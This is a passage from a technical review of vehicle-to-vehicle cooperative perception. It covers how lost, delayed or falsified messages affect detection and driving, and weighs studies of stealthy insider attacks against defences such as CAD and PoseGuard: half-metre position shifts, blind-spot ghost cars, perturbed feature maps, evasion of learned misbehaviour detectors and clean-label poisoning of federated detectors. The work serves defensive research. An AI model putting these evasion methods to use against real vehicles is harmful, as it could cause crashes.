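and chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that makes the combined variance P smallest. In one dimension, this always gives the full weight to the estimate with the smaller stated variance.

Suppose the car detects a vehicle 40 metres ahead with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres. A sender 10 metres from that vehicle reports a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, but has misjudged its own position by 2 metres. The method uses the sender's report and places the vehicle 2 metres from its true position, even though the car's own measurement was accurate. If the sender had included its 2-metre positioning uncertainty, the method would have kept the car's measurement. Neither study mentions including this uncertainty, so its omission may explain part of the result.

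Shared data was better than the car's own sensors for finding vehicles in all the conditions tested. It was worse for locating vehicles the car could already see when the senders' positioning errors exceeded the car's own measurement error and the software did not allow for them. A learned network does not automatically avoid this problem, but Ostendorf and colleagues found that training with position errors helps. This supports training on wrong values, specifically misplaced objects rather than random noise.

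### Records that would settle the question

Receivers in ordinary traffic could count the packets that fail the checksum and save their bits. If test vehicles sent messages with known content, researchers could identify which bits flipped and test how much a learned model could recover. They could also compare the number of packets that failed the checksum with the total number lost. If most lost packets never reached the decoder, keeping the damaged ones would help little.

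Receivers should also log messages that pass the checksum but fail the signature check. Radio damage should almost never cause this with a 32-bit checksum, so frequent failures would point to memory faults, software errors or an attacker. To identify accidental damage, an engineer could flip the bits of a failed message one at a time, rechecking the signature after each flip and then restoring the bit. If one version passes, the message was genuine and a single bit had changed.

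The log should also record how much correctly signed values differ from the car's own measurements once the sender or reported object comes into view. These differences would replace the assumed errors of 0.5 and 2 metres and show whether errors persist over time, provided the car's own position error is small or known.

Existing field tests provide only part of this data. Zhong and colleagues switched off message security so that each car kept the same identifier. This made missing messages easy to count but meant that failed signatures could not be recorded. They note that this method would not work in live traffic, where cars change pseudonyms. Failed checksums and signatures can be counted without a permanent identifier. In *Real-world performance evaluation of DSRC and C-V2X for automated vehicles*, Peker, Par and Turan (2025) evaluated message errors as well as packet loss on an automated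 bus. U.S. DOT's *LTE-V2X Analysis* offers data from large field tests but still lists its summary of the observations as forthcoming.

A modest fleet would produce enough data. If 1,000 cars each received 1,000 messages a second for an hour, they would log 3.6 billion messages. If every message that passed the checksum also passed the signature check, the true rate of signature failures among such messages would probably be below one in a billion. The sample would be too small to test the checksum's theoretical error rate, but it would reveal any fault that occurred more often between the checksum and the signature check.

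## Whether a careful sender can pass the checks

Honest senders often misjudge a position by half a metre or more, so a receiver that rejected every discrepancy would reject most genuine messages. Receivers therefore have to allow some error, and a sender who lies by less than that amount will usually pass. In recent tests, such small lies passed nearly every existing check. They often led to dangerous predictions in simulated traffic, but much less often in data from real roads.

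### What a tighter threshold costs

Suppose a car compares each position a neighbour reports with its own measurement of that position. For honest neighbours, the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The car raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | False alarms per 10,000 honest messages | Chance of catching a 1-metre lie | Chance of catching a 3-metre lie |
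|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 455 | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.5 m | 27 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 2 m | 0.6 | 2% | 98% |

All of these thresholds catch large lies, but a threshold that catches even half of the one-metre lies also flags one in 22 honest messages.

Reducing the position error in honest messages works better than tightening the threshold alone. If better positioning halved the standard deviation of that error to 0.25 metres, a threshold of 0.75 metres would flag the same 27 honest messages and catch 84 per cent of one-metre lies. Averaging 25 messages would cut the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1 metres, but only if their errors were independent. A satellite error that lasts several seconds would remain after averaging and look the same as a constant false offset.

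*Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) recommends the smallest possible detection threshold but warns of frequent false alarms in noisy conditions. In the simulated platoon of *Detection of Network and Sensor Cyber-Attacks in Platoons of Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), false data that stayed below the thresholds still caused a crash, though at a low relative speed. An attacker with a perfect model of the vehicles caused a high-speed crash without affecting the signal that the detector monitors.

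### Small changes to shared features

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of how much damage a barely visible change to a feature map can do. One vehicle could change each number in its map by at most 0.1. Random changes of that size had no effect, but changes calculated to mislead the receiver's network were very damaging when few honest vehicles took part. The table gives average precision in per cent, at an overlap threshold of 0.7, in scenes simulated from real lidar recordings. The vehicle counts include the receiver and the attacker.

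| Vehicles | Standard fusion, no attack | Standard fusion, attack | Median fusion, no attack | Median fusion, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 82.1 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 90.8 | 86.3 |

Standard fusion averages the incoming messages, so each honest message dilutes the false one. Taking the median limits the attacker's influence further, but loses two to three points when four or more vehicles are honest. Adding attackers reverses the benefit of having more vehicles. With three attackers among six vehicles, precision under standard fusion fell to 51.6 per cent when they worked separately and to 35.1 per cent when they coordinated.

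Adversarial training, which adds freshly calculated attacks to the training data, was the most effective defence. With two vehicles, it raised precision under attack from 7.6 to 83.4 per cent. With four vehicles, a network trained against one attacker scored 90.0 when it faced one and 75.3 when it faced three. Training against three attackers raised the score against three to 88.5 and lowered the score without an attack by less than half a point. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the defender has to know the type of attack in advance, and Li and colleagues later found that a network trained against one attack failed against another.

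Five years on, crude attacks of this kind are easy to catch. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, tested them against four defences, including CAD, the 2024 defence that compares occupancy maps. They also tested attacks that insert a single ghost car. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each defence stopped.

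| Attack | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | GCP | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes across the whole map, as in 2021 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One ghost car | 12.0 | 18.1 | 12.2 | 83.5 |
| One ghost car, with place and time chosen to avoid detection | 14.8 | 17.2 | 13.0 | 32.0 |

The perfect scores in the top row partly reflect a less careful attacker, who could change each number by up to 1.0 rather than 0.1, although the two limits were tested on different networks. The bottom row shows a weakness in CAD. Vehicles share maps of what they can see, and an insider can use those maps to find areas that no vehicle can see. CAD did better when the ghost persisted for three more frames, stopping 63.2 per cent of the attacks. The attack also fails where honest vehicles can together see the whole road.

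A ghost placed in a blind spot is hard to detect but often too far away to matter. *GLST* (2026) reports that an attack of this kind reduced precision less than PGD did but still caused a significant loss of detection. In a typical example, the nearest error was more than 20 metres from the receiving car.

### Moving a real car by half a metre

An attacker can create an error close to the receiving car by slightly shifting where a real vehicle appears to be, without inventing a vehicle. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) studied an insider who does this over several frames. If a car in the next lane seems to drift sideways, the receiving car may predict a lane change and brake. If a car blocking the lane seems to move out of it, the receiving car may brake too late.

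A sideways shift of half a metre is small enough to pass the checks. It makes a four-metre car cover two square metres of new ground. The paper gives CAD's alarm threshold as about 2.7 square metres in one passage and 1.7 in another. CAD counts only ground that another vehicle has marked as free. LUCIA, a defence that compares whole feature maps, fares worse because the attack alters less than 0.04 per cent of the map. On average, the sender's trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

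The team first tested single frames with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, using 300 cases from the simulated OPV2V dataset and 200 from V2X-Real, which was recorded on real vehicles. They set the defences to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of clean cases. PoseGuard is their own defence. All figures are percentages.

| Fusion network and dataset | Detection moved towards the false position | Detection overlapped the false position by more than half | Caught by CAD | Caught by PoseGuard |
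|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 94.0 | 75.0 | 50.3 | 96.0 |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 98.0 | 94.0 | 46.7 | 99.3 |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 96.3 | 93.3 | 72.7 | 98.0 |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 85.5 | 76.0 | 21.5 | 80.5 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as over 90 per cent success in causing detection errors on the two datasets. On OPV2V, the success rate is over 90 per cent for every network by the looser measure, but on V2X-Real it does not reach 90 per cent by either measure.

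They then limited each shift to 0.5 metres and attacked three consecutive frames in 102 driving scenes from OPV2V and 45 from V2X-Real. A scene counted as dangerous if the receiving car's software predicted that the other vehicle would come within 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking in common driving software. The ranges cover attackers with full, limited or no access to the prediction software.

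| Fusion network and dataset | Dangerous scenes | Caught by CAD | Caught by LUCIA or MADE | Caught by PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 19–50% | 11–13% | 5–7% | 80–84% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 28–46% | 6–8% | 7–9% | 58–59% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 24–46% | 5–6% | 5–8% | 76–77% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 7–11% | 5–7% | 4–6% | 49–53% |

Danger arose in up to half of the simulated scenes, but in at most one in nine on V2X-Real. Distance explains part of the difference, since without an attack the predicted gap averaged about 7 metres on V2X-Real and 4.6 on OPV2V. LUCIA and MADE, which both analyse feature maps, had detection rates near 5 per cent, about what chance would give at this setting. ROBOSAC and MATE, which tracks trust in each sender, caught no more than 5 per cent of attacks in the single-frame tests.

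Recorded traffic cannot react, so the team also ran 22 cases in the CARLA simulator. The car braked for no reason in 9 of 12 cases on clear roads, losing 11.7 kilometres per hour on average. In 4 of 10 cases with a stopped vehicle partly in the lane, it braked late, and some of these runs ended in collisions. The results were not fully repeatable, because on some roads the car braked in one run but not in a later one.

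### Checking one object at a time

PoseGuard catches more because it compares the senders' features inside individual objects' boxes instead of averaging over the whole scene. To choose which objects to check, it selects those that could affect the car's planned path, then keeps the ones for which the merged result conflicts with the car's own sensor data. The comparison takes less than 5 milliseconds, and PoseGuard flagged the attack in all 22 CARLA runs.

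The accuracy tests on recorded data used only the comparison inside the box and assumed that the car had already selected the right object. At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a car that checked one object ten times a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds. The two selection steps should reduce false alarms, but the study does not measure by how much.

A more cautious attacker could also do better against PoseGuard. PoseGuard caught a weaker version of the attack in only 9 to 15 per cent of cases, yet that version still made the detection overlap the false position by more than half in 42 to 68 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for the attacker and do not present PoseGuard as a complete defence.

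The shifted vehicle is often in plain view, so the receiving car could locate it with its own sensors and use shared data only for hidden objects. But the car would then need to know reliably which places it can see, which the team considers an open problem.

### Deceiving learned misbehaviour detectors

A dishonest sender has less room to falsify status messages than feature maps. Park, Park and Jeon (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Plausibility Checks in V2X Security*, tested an attack in which an insider slightly alters speed, acceleration and turning rate when a collision is less than three seconds away. The average change in speed was about 0.08 metres per second. Of 3,250 altered messages, 99.8 per cent passed the rule checks. The share that an LSTM detector caught fell from 98.7 to 42.2 per cent.

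The LSTM result is the more informative of the two. The attack started from messages that already passed the rules, so the 99.8 per cent shows only that tiny changes did not make those messages fail. The rules did little to separate genuine messages from false ones in this data. They rejected 79 per cent of each, mainly because the simulated cars change acceleration too abruptly. Two other learned detectors, a random forest and a simple neural network, performed no better than chance even before the attack.

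Park and colleagues also report that the attack raised the average apparent time to collision from 2.8 to 9.8 seconds. Such a small change in speed cannot normally do that. If a gap of 14 metres is closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 2.8 seconds, and reducing the closing speed by 0.08 metres per second raises it only to 2.85 seconds. The same reduction would raise it from 2.8 to 9.8 seconds only if the gap were about 30 centimetres and closing at 0.11 metres per second. The evidence that these messages hide real danger is therefore weak. The team proposed adversarial training, cleaning the input data and adding randomness to the detector as defences, but tested none of them.

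An attacker can also corrupt a detector during training. In federated learning, each vehicle trains a copy of the detector on its own data and shares the network weights instead of the data. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) studied vehicles whose training data contains altered examples. These examples are still labelled "genuine", but some of their values resemble those of false messages, so the detector learns to accept false messages with the same pattern.

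When a tenth of the genuine examples were altered, the attack succeeded more often as more vehicles were compromised. Accuracy on ordinary messages hardly changed, so a routine accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

The defence examines every example labelled "genuine" before training. It looks for values closer to those of known false messages, extreme values, similar examples labelled "false", poor agreement with the current detector, and near-identical copies. It relabels the most suspicious examples as false and removes some of the others. This kept the attack's success low without reducing ordinary accuracy. But each vehicle runs the defence on its own data, so an attacker who controls the vehicle's software could skip it.

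Sagduyu and colleagues also treat the conflict as a game in which both sides weigh success against cost. When an attack pays off only against an undefended system, and the defence costs less than the harm it prevents, both sides do best by acting unpredictably. The probabilities are

P(attack) = c_D / (r_A − r_D)

P(defend) = (r_A − c_A) / (r_A − r_D)

where r_A and r_D are the attack's success rates without and with the defence, and c_A and c_D are the costs of attacking and defending. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.1 and costs of 0.3 and 0.14, the attacker attacks 20 per cent of the time and the defender defends 71 per cent of the time. Halving the cost of the defence would halve the frequency of attacks. Real costs are unknown, so the model cannot predict how often attacks will happen.

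### Which messages do the most harm

A small false change to a message has more effect if it reaches the right vehicle at the right moment. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) ranked messages by how strongly a small change would affect the receiving agent's decision, and used the same measure to choose which agent to target and when. In their largest traffic game, up to 20 vehicles cross four junctions and can only stop or go.

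There were 0.14 collisions per run without an attack and 17 to 18 when the attacker altered messages in about half of the time steps. Most of the increase came from pushing the vehicle towards the action it rated worst. An attack that merely changed the action succeeded in every attacked step but caused only 0.16 collisions per run, because it acted when the choice hardly mattered. Altering the most sensitive messages instead of random ones made little difference in this game.

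Vehicles that had learned to communicate with a small set of fixed messages had far fewer collisions, at most 0.67 per run. Standen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, replacing each received message with the nearest valid one, which would remove small changes. This replacement would not help with positions, because almost every nearby value is valid. A defender could instead use the ranking to decide which messages to check most carefully, much as PoseGuard selects objects near the planned path.

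### What the attackers are assumed to know

| Study | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | One or more senders | The full network, or only messages overheard from other vehicles |
| Tao and colleagues | One sender | The full network, others' feature maps, and their occupancy maps if shared |
| Zhang and colleagues | One sender | The perception network and others' earlier messages, but not their current ones |
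| Park and colleagues | One sender with valid certificates | The rules and their limits |
| Sedar and Kalalas | Missing values in the detector's input | The average and spread of each field, but not the detector |
| Sagduyu and colleagues | Training data on several vehicles | Labelled false messages and the fields that matter most to the detector |
| Standen and colleagues | Messages to one agent | The full policy |

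An insider whose car runs the same perception network as the victim's already has a copy of it. Where the networks differ, keeping the victim's network secret would help against some attacks. With two vehicles, an attacker who knew the network reduced precision to 7.6 per cent, while one who had only overheard messages reduced it to about 72 per cent. But in a test by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker whose network differed from the victim's still succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases.

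The attack by Standen and colleagues is harder to carry out on the road, because changing someone else's message in transit would invalidate its signature. The attacker would have to compromise either the sender or the software that handles the message after the receiver has checked the signature.

### Measurements that would narrow the tolerance

A single threshold for all conditions must be loose enough for the conditions with the largest honest errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre between tall buildings and 0.25 metres on an open motorway, a common threshold of three standard deviations must be 3 metres, whereas a separate motorway threshold could be 0.75 metres. To set separate thresholds, receivers would have to sort their logs of honest errors by location, distance and satellite reception. They should not simply adopt a sender's stated accuracy, because a dishonest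 sender could claim poor accuracy to gain more tolerance.

The logs should also show how errors change during braking or turning. *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (2025) recommends training detectors to distinguish genuine manoeuvres from attacks, using neighbours' estimates, and varying the check over time so that an attacker cannot design a false message to pass it. Fleet operators could also map the places that honest vehicles usually cannot see, because comparing senders offers little protection there.

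Defenders also need to measure how much harm an attack can do without being detected. *Risk Assessment for Connected Vehicles under Stealthy Attacks on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Networks* (2021) provides methods for estimating how badly undetected attacks could disrupt a platoon with a given detector. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434 Risk Assessment* (2026), which studies lane keeping in a single vehicle, counts an attack as successful only if the vehicle leaves its safe limits while every monitor's alarm rate stays at or below 3 per cent. The altered status messages that Park and colleagues tested would fail by that standard, because the LSTM still flagged 42 per cent of them.

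## Whether faulty messages change how the vehicle drives

A wrong position or a missed object endangers someone only if the car drives differently because of it. In simulations of simple rule-based applications, most faults did no harm, because they came at an unimportant moment or made the car fall back to safe behaviour. The same faults can cause a crash when the timing is bad. The learned systems tested so far also lack some of the safeguards of rule-based ones.

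### Letting the traffic react

Most tests of cooperative perception use recorded data. Researchers alter a message, run the detector and count the errors, but the recording continues unchanged whatever the detector reports. Such open-loop tests cannot show whether an error would affect how the car drives. A car that misses a cyclist in one frame may detect the cyclist a tenth of a second later and still brake in time, while a car that detects the cyclist in 99 frames out of 100 may miss the one frame where it has to decide.

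In a closed-loop test, the car acts on the message, and its new position determines what its sensors detect and what it broadcasts next. An error can then fade or grow. Only a closed-loop test could reveal the sudden braking that small position shifts caused in the CARLA simulator.

To show that a message caused a collision, a closed-loop test needs a comparison run in which only the information differs, because the car might have crashed with perfect information too.

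### Platoons that trust the radio completely

Malik, Maleki and colleagues (2022), in *ComFASE*, ran an early large test of this kind. They simulated a platoon of four cars whose leader sped up and slowed down in a cycle of about five seconds, while the followers used radio messages to set their acceleration. The team delayed every message to and from the second car. They tested every combination of 15 delays from 0.2 to 3 seconds, 30 attack durations from 1 to 30 seconds and 25 starting points within the cycle, for a total of 11,250 runs. In 25 further runs, they simulated denial of service by blocking the second car's messages until the end of the run.

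Of the runs with delay, 5,923 (53 per cent) ended in a collision. Another 4,941 led to harder braking than usual, which the team still considered comfortable, and 386 had a negligible effect. All 25 denial-of-service runs ended in a collision.

Delays were most dangerous when they began while the leader was accelerating hard, because the followers kept responding to that acceleration after the leader had started to brake. If a follower accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared while the car ahead brakes at the same rate, a 5-metre gap closes in 1.8 seconds. Delays that began when the leader's acceleration was close to zero caused far fewer collisions. Lengthening the delay beyond 2.2 seconds made little difference, probably because the leader goes from accelerating to braking in only about 2.5 seconds, half a cycle. The third or fourth car ran into the one ahead in about a third of the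 collisions, although the attack targeted only the second car.

These cars had no radar or other distance sensor to fall back on, and the simulated communication had no safety or security mechanisms. The collision figures therefore show how a controller fails if it relies entirely on radio data, not how often a real platoon would crash. The group later modelled five kinds of jamming, compared four platoon controllers and gave one of them a fallback for partial loss of communication. Malik (2026) brings this later work together in *On the evaluation of the impact of jamming attacks*.

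### How old a message can get

A fallback needs a trigger, and the simplest one is the age of the newest message. Before running a simulation, Wu and colleagues calculate whether a planned fault can push this age past the application's limit. If a sender broadcasts every T seconds, a message takes L seconds to arrive, and k messages in a row go missing, the age reaches at least

kT + L

The delay limit for forward-collision warnings is 0.3 seconds. With a message period of 0.1 seconds and a latency of 0.05 seconds, two lost messages give a delay of 0.25 seconds and three give 0.35 seconds, so three losses are certain to exceed the limit.

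Two lost messages can be enough to exceed the limit, because the formula gives only a lower bound on the peak age of the information, and the true peak can be one full period higher. Suppose the last message before the gap leaves the sender at time 0, and the messages sent at 0.1 and 0.2 seconds are lost. The next one leaves at 0.3 seconds and arrives at 0.35. Just before it arrives, the car's newest information is 0.35 seconds old. The car is over the limit for only 0.05 seconds, so the breach matters only if the application makes a decision in that time.

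For late messages, the lower bound is L plus the additional delay. In the example, any additional delay above 0.25 seconds would breach the limit.

### Fifty fault scenarios and seven failures

Wu and colleagues tested six applications that follow fixed rules, such as stopping for a red light or braking when a car ahead reports an emergency stop. Their simulation can inject seven types of fault:

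| Fault | What happens | Effect on the message's apparent age |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | A set number of messages disappears | Rises |
| Burst drop | Messages disappear in clusters | Rises |
| Delay | Messages arrive late | Rises |
| Clock skew | The timestamp is wrong | Rises or falls |
| Freeze | New messages repeat an old value | None |
| Wrong lane assignment | MAP data links a lane to another lane's signal | None |
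| Position error | The reported position is off by a random or constant amount | None |

The simulation gives every test car an invisible twin with the same starting point, speed, route and rules. The car acts on the messages it receives, and the twin acts on the true state of the simulated world. The team blames communication only if the car violates the safety rule and the twin does not. If both violate it, the situation was dangerous anyway. The comparison becomes imperfect once the two take different paths, because the other traffic reacts only to the car.

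The team ran 112 scenes in CARLA, 100 without injected faults and 12 with them. In 60 of the 112, the car made at least one decision while its information was wrong or incomplete, but communication caused only one safety failure. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the information was wrong or incomplete would have raised 59 false alarms. The one failure came from the 12 scenes with injected faults, so the result does not mean that one fault in 60 is dangerous.

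A larger set of 50 fault scenarios, some of them deliberately weak or badly timed, produced seven failures. Most messages that were lost, late or outdated did no harm because the application detected or tolerated them. Messages with wrong content but a fresh timestamp were more likely to change what the car did.

Timing explains many of the harmless cases. At a traffic light, the car decides whether to stop at the last point where it can still do so comfortably. The simulation uses a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared, which puts that point 41 metres before the stop line at 50 kilometres per hour. In one scenario, the signal data froze only after the car had decided to stop, so the fault had no effect. When the team moved the fault so that the false signal lasted through the decision, the car entered the junction on red while its twin stopped.

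They then tried to turn the other 43 scenarios into failures. A search program varied the type, strength and timing of the fault and the vehicles' speeds and distances, and found a failure in 23 scenarios. Half of these took no more than eight simulation runs, and none took more than 27. Separately, they used a language model to analyse why each test had been harmless and rewrite its description, which produced failures in eight scenarios. The search also found failures in six of those eight, so the two methods together raised the number of scenarios with a failure from 7 to 32 of 50.

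Accidental faults would cause failures at a rate closer to 7 in 50, while an attacker who chose the moment could get closer to 32 in 50. But the search could make another vehicle reach the junction at the same time as the car, which few attackers could do. It also ran on a simplified simulator instead of CARLA, so some of the additional failures might not occur in the full simulation.

### Missing information that triggers no alarm

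An age limit works only if the car has received an earlier message. Wu and colleagues also tested situations in which it had not. In one, a leading car brakes hard while it is out of the third car's radio range and hidden from it by the second car. The third car learns of the braking in time only if the second car relays the warning.

| Second car | Third car brakes after | Smallest gap | Collisions in 10 runs |
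|---|---|---|---|
| Relays the warning | 1.5 s | 22.7 m | 0 |
| Has a radio but does not relay | 3.5 s | 0.1 m | 7 |
| Has no radio | 4.2 s | Not reported | 9 |

Without the relay, the third car could not react until the problem came into view. A jammer that blocked the relayed warning would probably have much the same effect, and the third car would have no indication of a fault.

A test with two cars on crossing roads gave a similar result. When both had radios, one gave way and they stayed at least 12.7 metres apart. When only one had a radio, they came within 5.6 metres and touched in 2 of 10 runs, the same as when neither had one. Losing all of one car's messages can therefore remove the whole benefit for both.

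### False messages in an hour of city traffic

Gaber and colleagues used their 76 attack profiles to study false content in a larger simulation of an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles. Of these, 374 were attackers and 150 others changed their speed in response to messages. Those 150 ran three rule-based applications for following the car ahead, responding to emergency-braking warnings and avoiding collisions at intersections. If the applications requested different speeds, the emergency-braking request took priority.

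The team ran the same traffic eleven times. The last column counts collisions in which at least one car was carrying out a command based on a falsified message.

| Attack group | Collisions | Change | Collisions linked to a false message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | – | 0 |
| Position and disappearance | 74 | +8 | 1 |
| Speed | 105 | +39 | 17 |
| Acceleration | 62 | −4 | 3 |
| Heading and turning rate | 75 | +9 | 0 |
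| Vehicle size | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Replayed and old data | 61 | −5 | 0 |
| Flooding | 65 | −1 | 0 |
| False identities and ghosts | 76 | +10 | 7 |
| Attacks on specific applications | 60 | −6 | 1 |
| All groups combined | 66 | 0 | 7 |

Only the false speeds clearly raised the number of collisions. If collisions happened independently, two runs with the same underlying risk would typically differ by about 11 collisions, and all the other changes are smaller than that. Flooding the channel produced about twice as many attacker messages as most other attacks but no increase in collisions.

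Collision totals can miss some of the harm. The run with false vehicle sizes and the run with all groups combined had the same number of collisions as the run without attacks. But encounters in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding rose from 794 to 861 and 859 respectively, or about 8 per cent. Each count comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

In one collision, a stationary car reported a speed of 166 kilometres per hour. The car behind it therefore set a target speed of 65 kilometres per hour, accelerated from near standstill and hit the stationary car two seconds later at 24 kilometres per hour. A basic check that the reported speed and position were consistent would have detected the false speed, and so would radar.

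A false message can also affect cars that never use it. In the combined run, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, so car A behind it began to move. Car A then truthfully broadcast its new speed, and car B started moving in response. Car B could have checked every message it used and found nothing wrong. A study that alters recorded messages cannot reproduce this, because car A would not have moved in the recording.

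The simulation results have several limitations. The team used one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so the results do not show how much the collision counts vary by chance. Message security was off, although this matters little for attacks by insiders. Most importantly, the team disabled the simulator's safe-speed check while a car was carrying out an application's command. This check normally keeps a car from driving too fast to stop behind the one ahead, and would probably have prevented the collision with the stationary car. Its absence may also help explain why 66 collisions occurred in an hour without any attack.

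### Learned perception behind the wheel

The applications in both studies follow rules that an engineer wrote. The effects of an error are harder to predict in a learned system. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, connected four learned cooperative detectors to an automated driving system in CARLA. Roadside units supplied the shared lidar data.

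They started with 32 routes and kept only those the car completed without a violation when it had perfect perception. This plays a similar role to Wu's invisible twin, because it rules out routes the driving software could not handle anyway. All the reported collision rates are multiples of one nineteenth, which suggests 19 routes remained.

The team then delayed the shared data by 0.5 to 1 second. In a separate test, they added errors to the sender's position of up to 0.6 metres in each direction and a rotation of up to 0.6 degrees. The table gives driving scores like those in the SafeCoop tests, and the collision columns show the reported rates converted to numbers of routes out of 19.

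| Perception | Score, normal | Score, delay | Score, position error | Collisions, normal | Collisions, delay | Collisions, position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Late fusion | 78.9 | 71.2 | 74.3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 | 71.2 | 62.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Car on its own | 69.1 | – | – | 7 | – | – |

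Sharing raised the average score by 9.1 points in normal conditions. Delay reduced this gain to 1.0 point, and position errors reduced it to 0.4. Position errors of this size are ordinary, since satellite positioning alone can easily be off by half a metre. The delays were long for a radio link but could occur if congestion and slow processing combined.

The collision figures are weaker evidence. Across all four systems, collisions rose from 21 in 76 drives to 27 with either fault, a difference that chance could easily produce. The results for individual systems differ by only one to three routes, so they cannot show that one type of fusion is safer than another.

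An age limit of half a second would have discarded all the delayed data, leaving the car to drive on its own sensors alone, with a score of 69.1. That would have helped the car with V2X-ViT, which scored 65.1 with the delayed data, but the other three systems scored slightly above 69.1 with it. The right limit may therefore depend on how well a system handles delay.

### Which perception errors precede a violation

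Guo and colleagues also examined which errors went together with violations, meaning a collision, leaving the road or failing to complete the route. They counted the errors in the last ten seconds of each drive and separated those cooperation introduced from those it failed to correct.

When the sender's position was wrong, violations were most clearly linked to objects that the car had located correctly by itself but misplaced after fusion. Each additional error of this type raised the odds of a violation by 16.9 per cent. If a drive starts with a 30 per cent chance of a violation, ten additional errors would raise it to about 67 per cent. Ten is a realistic number, since with V2X-ViT, drives that ended in a violation averaged 14.7 such errors, compared with 4.0 in other drives. With delayed data, each additional error raised the odds by 13.7 per cent.

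The link does not prove that the errors caused the violations, because a crowded junction could cause both. The statistical evidence is also uncertain. Six error types and three conditions gave 18 possible links, and about one would look significant by chance. Five looked significant, but none would pass a strict correction for the number of tests.

Two examples show more directly how an error can lead to a crash. In one, delayed data made the system miss a vehicle crossing an intersection, so the car hit it without slowing down. In the other, a position error misplaced a pedestrian who was stepping out from behind an obstacle, and the car braked too late to avoid hitting them. With normal communication, the car avoided both collisions.

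### Why detection scores are a poor guide

*CooTest* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier tool from the same group, measures only how faults affect detection. It automatically alters lidar recordings from real cooperating cars and compares the detections before and after. Because the objects on the road stay the same, the detections should too, so nobody has to label the altered data by hand.

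The tests covered six detectors. These are the average losses for four communication faults:

| Fault | Strength | Loss of average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers anywhere in the feature map | Any share of the map | 20.3% |
| Random numbers in whole channels of the map | Any share of the channels | 16.0% |
| Delay | Up to 0.3 s | 8.3% |
| Position error | Up to 0.2 m and 2 degrees | 1.8% |

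Lost precision seems a poor basis for ranking faults, because it counts a misplaced car 80 metres away the same as one directly ahead. In this table, random numbers in the feature map reduced precision most and position errors least. But today's radios hardly ever deliver random numbers, since the checksum removes damaged packets, and in the driving tests somewhat larger position errors removed almost all the benefit of sharing. The two studies used different data and error sizes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

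*CooTest* is more useful for finding cases where cooperation makes a car lose or misplace an object it had detected by itself. After retraining on the altered recordings, the six detectors made 26 to 76 per cent fewer of these errors. In the driving study, misplaced objects of this kind were most strongly linked to violations, so the retraining may well make driving safer. However, *CooTest* tested the retrained networks only on detection, not in a driving car.

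### A planner can look robust because it ignores messages

Faulty messages appear much less harmful in open-loop tests of learned planners than in the closed-loop tests. *Defer to Plan* (2026) compares a new planner with CoDriving, an established cooperative driving system, by measuring the average distance between the planned path and the correct one. Under the strongest position noise tested, this distance rose from 61.8 to 65.2 centimetres for CoDriving and from 59.9 to 62.3 for the new planner. A delay of 0.6 seconds increased it by less than 3 per cent for both.

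A few centimetres would hardly matter on the road, but the average covers entire drives, and most of the time the shared data should not change anything. A planner that ignored all messages would score perfectly on this kind of robustness test.

Learned planners gain little in training from using messages. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) examined the training data of V2Xverse, the platform on which CoDriving was trained. The car itself could see 97.7 per cent of the 7,158 objects and events that made the expert driver brake. The expert never braked for a road user ahead that only the roadside unit could see. A network that imitates this expert can perform well without learning to brake for a hidden pedestrian. COOPERNAUT avoided this problem by training on situations in which the shared view decides the outcome.

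CoSel takes the decision about shared data away from the planner. The planner uses only the car's own sensors and proposes several paths and speeds. A second network predicts where other road users will go, using both the car's own detections and shared ones. A fixed rule then picks the proposal closest to the planner's first choice that is safe enough. The probability that a proposal is safe is the product, over all objects, of

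(1 − e) + e · s

where e is the probability that the object exists and s is the probability of avoiding it if it does.

One test removed pedestrians from the car's own sensor data in 72 scenarios but left the shared data intact. CoSel's collisions rose only from 17 to 19, while CoDriving's rose from 19 to 32. The planner without CoSel's safety rule collided in 50. CoSel therefore makes much better use of shared data when the car's own sensors fail.

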